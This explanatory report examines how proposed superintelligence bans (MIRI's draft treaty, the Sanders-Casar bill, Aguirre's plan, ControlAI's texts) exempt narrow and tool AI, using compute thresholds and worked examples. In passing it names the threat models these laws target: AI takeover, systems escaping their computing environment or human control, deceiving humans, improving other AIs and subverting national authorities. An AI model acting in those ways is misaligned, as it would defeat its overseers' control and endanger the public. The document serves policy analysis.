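# Exemptions for narrow and tool AI in proposed bans on superintelligence

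## What does a superintelligence ban exempt, and why?

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading AI companies say they are trying to, and a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators want to ban it by law or treaty. Most of them promise that AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps with medical diagnosis or drives cars would stay legal. A provision that keeps such AI legal is called an exemption, or carve-out.

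The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Scientists and public figures signed it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

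That sentence contains nothing about permitted AI. The paragraph of context above it begins with the hope that "AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", but the organisers don't define a tool there, or say whether a general chatbot counts as one or who would decide. The institute's press release on the Statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is slightly more specific and describes tools that "solve specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond". In it, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, lists science, medicine and productivity among the things people want powerful AI tools for. Productivity doesn't fit well with the description of tools for specific problems, since people often get it from general assistants.

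The definition of superintelligence is also inconsistent. The context paragraph says it outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's release says "most". A system that beat everyone at most tasks, but not nearly all, would be banned only under the release's definition. This inconsistency is forgivable in a petition, and brevity presumably helped get both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice to sign, but people who draft statutes and treaties have to be more precise.

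### The basic terms

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training is the process of finding good weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains that a computer scores the network's output on a task, works out which small changes to the weights would raise the score, makes those changes, and repeats this a huge number of times. For the large models behind chatbots, developers usually start with pre-training on a very large amount of text, then fine-tune the model towards the behaviour they want. Inference is running the trained network to get an answer.

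Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. He also estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, it would take them around a billion years to match the training of a model of that class. A developer trains a model once and can then copy the weights and run them as often as the hardware allows, so a rule that covers only training doesn't restrict the use of models that already exist.

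Narrow AI is competent in one domain or at one task. The standard example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It cannot draft a letter or play chess. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) cites it as a narrow system that already benefits people, because researchers can use its predictions to look for medicines and understand diseases. Aguirre adds that people can also recognise a narrow system by its predictable scope, even when they cannot predict its results. For example, people cannot foresee every move a top chess program will make, but they know it will only play chess.

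General-purpose AI is competent across many unrelated domains. The same chatbot, for example, can translate, write code, explain tax forms and discuss a medical result. OpenAI's Astra is also general-purpose AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on Astra's release day in September 2026 that it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks.

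Some people call language models narrow because developers train them to do one thing, predict the next piece of text. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, and he seems right, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training on this one task produces a surprisingly general system. A drafter who defined narrowness by the training task, rather than by what the finished system can do, might accidentally exempt every chatbot.

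Tool and agent mark a different contrast. Tool AI answers or computes when asked and leaves goals, plans and actions to people. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot why a piece of software crashes, reads the reply and fixes the fault by hand. The chatbot has worked as a tool. A coding agent with the same request opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The model inside may be identical in both cases. The agent has a scaffold around it, ordinary software that supplies memory, a loop in which to act, and access to things like a file system or a web browser. (Engineers call those last items "tools" as well, so an agent "uses tools" without being tool AI.)

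AI developers have not settled how much self-direction makes a system an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition and compared two companies' versions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that sends each incoming invoice through a model in five fixed steps and then pays it arguably fits OpenAI's definition, but it does not fit Anthropic's because a human programmer chose the steps. A law that banned or exempted "agents" without defining the term further would leave that program's status unclear.

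Aguirre uses "tool AI" more broadly, for the systems he wants societies to build instead of superintelligence. The systems in his category are all under human control, but they can have some autonomy. He includes advanced coding assistants and even "competent but narrow and controllable agents", which are not tools in the stricter sense used here.

### Narrow, passive and weak are different things

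When people casually call an AI system "just a tool", they conflate three ideas: that it handles a narrow range of tasks, that it acts only when asked, and that it is not very capable. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

AlphaFold is narrow and passive, but it predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, classes it as superhuman for that reason. The company is rating its own product, though the rating does not look controversial. The rating comes from "Levels of AGI", a scheme in which Morris and colleagues graded systems separately by performance and by breadth. The version of their grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish in the top row for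 performance, along with artificial superintelligence, which is marked "not yet achieved". In this scheme, AlphaFold differs from superintelligence only in breadth. Autonomy is not part of the grading. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension, which describes how people and the system work together.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, scored four real systems on scales from 0 to 5. Efficacy in their scheme means the power to affect the surroundings, which is greater on a public road than on a simulated game board. (They also scored the complexity of each system's goals, left out here.)

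| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two language models are long out of date, and a current coding agent would surely score higher on autonomy than either, but the table still shows that a more autonomous system isn't always more general. The car is the most autonomous of the four systems but is less general than the chatbots, while ChatGPT-3.5 is general and the least autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once somebody changes its scaffold or its environment. The last two rows suggest this but don't prove it, because they compare different models.

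An AI system can be weak without being narrow or a tool. A small language model in a scaffold is general and agentic, since it can attempt tasks in any field on its own initiative. But it does nearly all of them badly, and few people would fear it.

Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which he thinks only humans have combined so far. A ban on that combination could in principle exempt any system that lacks one of the three. In practice, each term drafters use to define an exemption covers only one property. An exemption for "narrow" AI allows systems that are superhuman or highly autonomous. An exemption for "tools" allows highly general models, provided that they act only when asked. An exemption for models below a size limit restricts neither generality nor autonomy, and depends on small models being weak.

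### Why drafters exempt anything

Serious proposals to ban superintelligence need exemptions because they forbid much more than superintelligence itself. A ban on superintelligence alone would not cover AlphaFold, for example. Nobody knows in advance which step in AI development would be the fatal one, so drafters also prohibit earlier steps. The most detailed example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its parties would renounce all activities that "materially advance toward ASI", and anyone who trained a model beyond the agreed limits without authorisation would count as trying to build superintelligence. A rule that broad could prohibit a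 large medical model that no one fears, and the exemption is meant to allow such models.

The most obvious reason to exempt narrow and tool AI is to keep its benefits. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, whose parties affirmed that the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology should be open to all of them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft names medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as applications that would still be allowed. Exemptions could also help in bargaining. States do not want to fall behind their rivals, and Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could persuade reluctant countries to join. Even with the exemptions, they list the loss of some beneficial AI capabilities among their plan's drawbacks.

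Drafters also want to limit the ban to systems they think nobody could control. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that a person decides to use a nuclear bomb, whereas superintelligent systems would be agents that pursue their own objectives without human control. Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, does not go on to say what should stay legal, but the argument suggests that ordinary regulation should cover AI that people can still direct.

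By the drafters' own account, an exempted system may still be dangerous. Scher and colleagues attribute most of the large-scale risks of advanced AI to people using increasingly capable tools, for example to create new biological weapons, launch cyberattacks or carry out mass surveillance. They treat these dangers as secondary because humanity could probably survive them, while an AI takeover would be permanent. Aguirre likewise calls the risks of tool AI serious but governable. The case for exempting such systems therefore rests on a judgement about which disasters are recoverable. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic could be as permanent as a takeover has reason to want narrower exemptions than the drafters do.

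The two reasons can also conflict. General chatbots are useful to many people, which argues for keeping them, but developers also use them to build agents, which is where the worry about control begins. Scher and colleagues deal with this largely by date. People could keep using today's models, but developers could not train much more capable general ones.

### Three ways of writing the exemption

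A ban can exempt AI systems through its definition of what is forbidden, because anything outside that definition stays legal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, takes this approach, defining superintelligence partly by human-level performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A ban can also set a threshold below which developers need no permission, such as the 10^22 FLOP of training compute in the Scher draft. Or it can let an authority license particular systems or activities after review. The Scher draft would allow this for self-driving vehicles and medical technology even above 10^24 FLOP, where training is otherwise banned.

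Whether any of these can deliver what the campaigns promise depends partly on whether the draft texts exempt the systems that their sponsors describe in speeches. The technical questions include whether a limit on computing power can separate protein models from chatbots, whether scientific models stay narrow as they grow, and whether anyone can stop a tool from becoming an agent or several permitted systems from adding up to a forbidden one. A ban would also have to settle the legal status of general-purpose models already in use and of narrow systems that could do great harm, and inspectors would have to be able to tell which systems are exempt. The remaining questions are political: whether to exempt whole categories or license systems one at a time, whether exemptions win a ban more support, and whether they tend to widen until little of the ban is left.

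## How do the draft laws and treaties draw the line?

Drafters who promise to exempt useful AI have to define the exemption in terms that a court or an inspector could apply. Four proposals approach this quite differently: the agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human*, and the texts of the campaign group ControlAI.

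### MIRI's treaty: could the system destroy humanity?

MIRI has published two versions of its treaty. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The introduction to the later one, by Scher and colleagues, describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". This is a test of breadth, much like the one in the campaigners' statements. The definition in Article II, which would bind the parties, instead covers any AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

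The two descriptions do not cover the same systems. An AI that was extremely good at strategy, hacking and biology but bad at poetry might well be able to destroy humanity without being smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The drafters presumably preferred the destruction test because it directly describes the outcome they fear.

On a plain reading, the word "plan" also keeps biological design tools out of the definition of superintelligence, however dangerous they are. These are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Such a tool might help somebody make a pathogen, but the person would do the planning.

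Nobody can run the destruction test. A developer could always argue that a model would fail at some step of the plan, and the only conclusive proof otherwise would be the model carrying out the plan. Article II of the If Anyone Builds It draft therefore also presumes that unauthorised training beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, and it contains no way to rebut this presumption. A company that trained an enormous X-ray-reading model without authorisation could not defend itself by showing that the model knows only about X-rays.

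In practice, then, the presumption would decide nearly all cases, based on the amount of training compute and on permission. Neither the definition nor the presumption mentions how many subjects a system is good at. The treaty instead protects narrow AI through its rules on research and through carve-outs that its agency can approve by vote.

Article I of the earlier draft makes the exemption partly a benefit of joining the treaty. Some AI would be allowed only under international supervision, and only for countries that join. A country outside the treaty would lose the right to carry out the supervised activities, or to own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unmonitored, even if it wanted them only for its hospitals.

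### Which research could continue

Article VIII of MIRI's proposed agreement also restricts research, because limits on training alone would not stop developers from using better algorithms to get more capability out of the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues describe these restrictions as aimed narrowly at research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would undermine the agreement, for instance by making violations harder to detect.

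Article VIII of the later draft also permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as diagnostics, drug discovery, materials and climate. The earlier draft's Article VIII has no such clause. Its preamble expresses a wish to preserve access to the benefits of AI, but a preamble usually only guides how a treaty is interpreted and doesn't grant permission. Moving the promise into an operative article is an improvement for scientists who want to know what research they may do.

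How much the clause protects is less clear, because it sorts research by purpose, while the danger the drafters worry about comes from methods. Article II of the If Anyone Builds It draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" very broadly. The definition covers architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training), the selection and generation of data, and all kinds of training algorithms. It does not cover techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompting.

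Suppose a radiology lab invents an optimiser that halves the cost of training its tumour detector. The later agreement encourages research on diagnostics, but the same optimiser might halve the cost of training a language model, and Article VIII exists to restrict research on general training methods. Or suppose several hospitals that can't share patient records work out how to train one model across many small computers in different cities. That is an ordinary aim in medical AI, but it is also a way to train without a large data centre, and inspectors rely on large data centres being hard to hide. Somebody would have to decide whether these projects count as encouraged or restricted research, because their medical application would not settle it.

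The earlier draft also allowed the boundary to move. The agency's Director-General could change the limits of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last thirty days, after which it would need approval from a fifteen-member Executive Council. That flexibility makes sense when algorithms improve quickly, but a lab could begin a project legally and find it restricted a month later. A clause that encourages medical research would at least give the lab an argument against the restriction.

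### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill with a short summary on 3 September 2026 and introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September. The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates.

In the summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence fairly broadly, as any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced bill requires more. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise reports that the bill covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability.

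These small changes in wording affect which systems the ban would reach. Under the summary's wording, an AI would qualify if it only matched human performance. Because the summary refers to domains *or* tasks, a system might also qualify while working in a single field. For example, a hospital system might equal doctors at fifty separate tasks, from reading scans and spotting drug interactions to writing discharge letters. It would work only in medicine, but fifty tasks is arguably a broad range. The introduced wording would not cover this system, because it could not plausibly beat people at *most* domains or tasks.

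Counting tasks is still awkward because there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks, and a lawyer could make a system look broad or narrow by dividing the list more or less finely. The summary also leaves unclear whether "human" performance means that of an ordinary adult or the best expert, and the two differ greatly in a subject like mathematics.

The bill also counts a system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, a test that resembles MIRI's. Sanders and Casar wrote in their summary that disempowerment includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Undermining" is much vaguer than "overthrowing", and an opponent of the bill could ask whether an AI that runs a successful propaganda campaign would qualify.

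Neither test quite matches how the sponsors describe the bill. In a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Sanders speaks of banning "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar of systems "too powerful to control". But the bill would ban a system that beats people at most tasks even if it obeyed every instruction, while an unruly program that only trades shares would pass both tests.

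The bill also pauses work on "advanced AI" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules in place. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This definition doesn't depend on the breadth of a system's abilities either, so the pause would apply to a protein model trained with that much compute as well as to a chatbot.

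#### The precursor characteristics

For narrow AI, the most important part of the bill is probably its ban on systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, who criticises the bill in the magazine Reason, quotes its definition of this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. It bans developing, possessing or funding a system that has any one of them, and deploying it even inside the company that built it.

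Schlangen quotes the first characteristic as the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and notes that hacking into computers is another. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more:

- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
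- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

The sponsors' summary of 3 September contains no exemption for narrow, medical or scientific AI, and press accounts of the introduced bill do not mention one. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed excitement about possible "medical breakthroughs". His assurance holds for the pause, since most medical models are trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. But the precursor ban, as Schlangen describes it, applies to any system with a listed characteristic, so even a small model could be banned.

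Developers who are unsure where the line falls would risk severe penalties. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who violate their bill, and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for organisations. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher who suspected that a narrow model might have one of the six characteristics, and kept working on it, would therefore risk prison.

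### Aguirre's overlap of three properties

Aguirre would ban only systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The bill, leaving aside its ban on superintelligence itself, would ban any system with at least one of six precursor characteristics. Adding a condition to Aguirre's definition can only narrow the ban, whereas adding a characteristic to the bill's list can only widen it. Aguirre's wording is therefore likely to err by allowing dangerous systems, and the bill's by forbidding harmless ones.

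Under Aguirre's test, AlphaFold is legal on two separate grounds, because it falls outside both A (autonomy) and G (generality). A self-driving car is legal because it falls outside G. Of the four proposals, this one protects narrow AI most clearly, because low generality is enough to exempt a system, however accurate it becomes.

Autonomy, generality and intelligence are matters of degree, so somebody has to choose what counts as "high". If regulators adopted scales from 0 to 5, like those of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and treated 4 as high, an agent that scored 5 for autonomy, 5 for intelligence and 3 for generality would be legal, although it would alarm most people who support a ban. Developers would also have a reason to keep one score just under the cut-off. Regulators could lower the cut-offs, but that might ban ordinary chatbots and coding assistants, which Aguirre wants to keep.

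### ControlAI's prohibited behaviours

ControlAI's older plan, *A Narrow Path*, would ban both particular behaviours and "unbounded" systems. The behaviours include AIs improving other AIs and AIs breaking out of the computing environment their developers put them in. A system is unbounded, roughly, if nobody can determine the limits of its abilities before running it. This is an unusual and rather good way to protect narrow AI. Developers would have to show what a system cannot do, which is easy for a chess program and close to impossible for a large language model.

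ControlAI's later *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a bill, written with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, that would prohibit superintelligent AI in the UK and monitor and restrict its precursors. The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses what appears to be the same bill, under the name Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, so its wording is mainly of interest as a model for other drafters.

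The bill, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, would curb AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Miotti, ControlAI's head, similarly describes superintelligence as fully autonomous, vastly more capable than humans, and able to overpower a country's national security institutions. Of these three traits, the quoted test includes only the last, the power to defeat the authorities.

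The British test is broader than MIRI's definition in two respects. Disabling the authorities of one country is much easier than destroying humanity, and the quoted words do not require the system to plan. A program that could only find and exploit flaws in military networks would be narrow by any ordinary standard, but it would seem to meet the British test if it could disable air defences, even with a human operator choosing every target.

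### A mammogram reader and a coding agent

Two everyday systems show how much the choice of test matters: a model that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist, and a coding agent that a firm uses to maintain online shops.

| Proposal | Mammogram reader | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Legal within the training limits, or under a carve-out | Legal to run on an existing model; new training beyond the limits is illegal |
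| S. 5493 | Legal, unless it counts as modifying its own functions | Illegal if it can automate or greatly accelerate AI research |
| Aguirre's three properties | Legal | Depends on whether its generality counts as high |
| *A Narrow Path* | Legal | Illegal if it improves other AIs, or if nobody can delimit its abilities |
| UK bill | Legal | Legal, unless its hacking ability threatens the authorities |

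The restrictions would barely affect the mammogram reader, as the campaigns promise. The only doubt comes from the precursor about self-modification. Some medical systems could keep learning after a hospital installs them, adjusting their weights whenever a radiologist corrects a mistake. An engineer would probably say that a separate training program changes the model, so the model does not change itself, but a prosecutor might not care about the distinction. Sensible officials would surely leave such a system alone, but a developer who could face prison would want the text to say that it is allowed.

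The coding agent is a harder case because it can do much more than its job requires. The firm uses it only on online shops, but the code that trains a neural network is also code, and an agent that can repair a checkout page can usually attempt to work on a training script. AI companies already use agents this way. AISI's *Technical primer*, a November 2026 explainer from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

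Whether this amounts to a capacity to "automate" AI research depends on how a court reads the verb. Today's agents qualify if automating a process means taking over parts of it, but not if it means doing all of it without people, since people still choose the research directions. The bill's other phrase, "greatly accelerate", would cover many partial cases anyway. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Doubling the pace seems like a great acceleration for both me-too products and frontier models, although Schlangen allows that "greatly" is open to debate.

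ControlAI's older plan and S. 5493 may differ on whether they ban AIs from *improving* other AIs or ban the *capacity* to do so. Under the first kind of ban, the firm could keep its agent for online shops and would break the law only by setting it to work on training code. A ban on capacity would apply whatever the firm intended. This is safer against theft and misuse, because someone who steals the agent may not share its owner's good intentions, but it also rules out an exemption based on what customers use the system for. The difference may not help the firm much under ControlAI's plan, since the language model inside the agent is probably unbounded.

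Aguirre's examples suggest that he would allow the agent, since he counts advanced coding assistants among the tools worth building. The agent is clearly autonomous and clearly intelligent at programming, so its status depends on how general it is. It is narrow if judged by its job, but general if judged by the language model inside it, which could also discuss contract law.

MIRI's treaty is the strictest of the proposals about training, yet its definitions include no rule against agents as such. Putting an existing model into a scaffold does not change the model's weights, so the If Anyone Builds It draft does not count it as a training run or include it in the definition of frontier methods. The draft relies on existing models being too weak to be dangerous, whatever software people wrap around them.

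### Why a single trait catches narrow systems

Unlike a test of breadth, a test for a single trait doesn't automatically exempt systems that do only one kind of thing. Narrow systems with one of the precursor characteristics in S. 5493 are easy to find.

Engineers have long used software that searches automatically for better neural network designs. This software can do nothing else, but it automates part of AI research. A program that probes a company's network for weaknesses so that the company can repair them may have the capacity to hack. A poker program that bluffs is deceiving humans, in the sense that it tries to mislead them about its cards. A more serious case is a model that predicts which mutations would help a virus evade antibodies. It is valuable to vaccine designers, but it might also "uplift" someone designing a biological weapon. None of these systems is close to outperforming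 people in most domains or tasks.

A defender of the bill could reasonably reply to some of these examples that the definition refers to characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and bluffing at poker does not plausibly lead there. If a court treated that phrase as a separate requirement, it could find that the poker program falls outside the definition. But the bill also lists the six characteristics by name, and a court might equally conclude that Congress had already decided that each of them could lead to superintelligence. In that case, the phrase would explain why the list exists without narrowing it.

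There is also a good case for testing single traits. Evaluators can check whether a model breaks into a test network and get a fairly definite answer, whereas "generality" has no standard measurement. A single trait can also give a warning before the other dangerous properties appear. Someone who waits for high autonomy, generality and intelligence to appear together may find that the system is already too capable to switch off. Some supporters of a ban would also be happy for it to cover a narrow model that helps people design pathogens, even though such a model is a poor example of a step towards superintelligence.

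But this last argument is about a different danger. A law against biological weapons could deal with a virus model directly and set conditions that suit vaccine research, such as secure access for approved laboratories. A superintelligence ban that covers the same model through a list of precursors can only prohibit it, which makes the promise about medical AI harder to believe.

A drafter could keep most of the benefit of the trait tests by counting a precursor only when it appears in a general-purpose system. The coding agent would probably still be illegal because it contains a language model. The poker program, the network-design software and the virus model would be legal under the ban, and other laws could restrict them as needed. The drawback is that regulators would have to decide which systems are general-purpose, and the only numerical measure of a model in these texts is the computing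 power used to train it.

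## Can a limit on computing power tell narrow systems from general ones?

Drafters like to base limits on training compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, and nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities. Training compute is measured in operations, which are fairly easy to define and count. Arms control also offers precedents for numerical limits, such as the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That left less to argue about than a ban on "large" tests would have.

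Counting operations doesn't show what a model has learned, so a compute limit can separate narrow systems from general ones only if general systems need much more compute.

### MIRI's three limits

Article IV of the draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold), requires approval for runs between 10^22 (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. The If Anyone Builds It draft uses the same three numbers and calls them best guesses that need more study.

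Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the training compute of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect models below the line to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and they want a buffer in case algorithms improve. They chose 10^22 FLOP because models of that size had seemed harmless so far, and because a hobbyist would not reach it by accident. They settled for the 10^23 limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had released many of them openly. Governments can't realistically stop people from running those models, but they might stop people from changing them much.

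The limits also fit the amount of hardware that the agreement lets people keep without monitoring, which is 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025). An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and roughly twice that in the less precise FP8 format. Real training runs waste some of this, so Scher and colleagues assume that the chips achieve half of their peak:

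16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could easily and secretly cross the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to cross the upper limit of 10^24.

The middle band matters as much as the ban for narrow AI, and the two drafts treat it differently. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a developer could normally start if the agency had not replied within 30 days. The later draft requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse. It also limits the developer to techniques on an approved list. A hospital that wanted to train a mid-sized model with an unusual design would find the later draft's procedure much harder.

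### Narrow models measured against the limits

A common rule of thumb for the compute of a language model, or of any model with a similar design, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights. Tokens are pieces of the data, such as parts of words, amino acids or letters of DNA. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the figure in MIRI's draft.

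The rule works badly for models like AlphaFold 3, which reuse a small number of parameters many times. For these models, the table instead gives the number of chips multiplied by the training time and the chips' speed, which is assumed to be 30% of the peak for an Nvidia A100. Those estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The model sizes, token counts and training times come from the developers named in the first column.

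| Model and developer | Domain | Basis | FLOP | A new run of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (Microsoft) | Weather and air quality | 32 chips, about 2.5 weeks | 5 × 10^21 | Free |
| GAIA-1 (Wayve) | Simulated driving video | 64 chips and 32 chips, 15 days each | 1 × 10^22 | On the approval line |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind) | Structures of proteins and other molecules | 256 chips, about 20 days | 4 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
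| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | General language | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | General language | 14 billion parameters, 9.8 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | Proteins | Developer's own total, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | DNA | 40 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |
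| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | General language | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |

GAIA-1 is an imperfect example of self-driving AI because it generates realistic driving scenes and does not steer a car. Companies publish little about the models that steer cars.

The two largest biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, are above the ban's limit and two small general-purpose language models are below it, so no single limit could separate the narrow systems from the general ones among these eight. A limit low enough to ban Llama 3.1 8B would also ban both biology models. Raising the limit enough to allow Evo 2 would also allow both small language models and come close to allowing DeepSeek-V3.

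ESM3 exceeded the training limit by only 7%, and its developers could presumably have trained it on slightly less data and lost very little. Evo 2 used more than twice the limit. Both would remain legal to use, since Article IV restricts new training. But the post-training limit would let Evo 2's owners train it on only about 420 billion more tokens per run, less than 5% of its original training data. The drafters foresaw cases like these, and the agency they propose could license a run above the limit.

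The small language models are also capable enough to pose risks. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic text, much of it from OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o, and reported that Phi-4 then beat GPT-4o on some science and mathematics tests. Phi-4's compute total does not include the compute used to train GPT-4o. The draft agreement lets people keep running old models, so a developer could use one to write the training data for a new model and count only the new model's training. Inspectors might object when they review the run, but they would need grounds other than its compute total.

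A compute limit works much better for smaller models. Aurora used about 0.5% of the banned amount of compute, and AlphaFold 3 used 4%. Most medical models are smaller still, so the campaigners' assurances hold for most narrow AI that people use today. Only the largest scientific models are a problem, although those may be the ones scientists most want to build next.

### Higher limits

Other proposals set higher limits. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests capping training at 10^27 FLOP and also capping how fast anyone may run a model. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, which requires safety frameworks and does not ban anything, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

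None of the narrow models in the table reaches even 10^25, so a drafter who mainly wants to protect science might choose one of these higher limits. But that may also exempt capable general models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish said a limit of 10^26 alone could miss quite capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers, though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most.

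### Better algorithms

A fixed limit permits more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, matching the abilities of a 10^24 FLOP model would take about 10^23 FLOP after two years and 10^22 after a little over four. Anyone could then train such a model in a week on 16 unmonitored chips.

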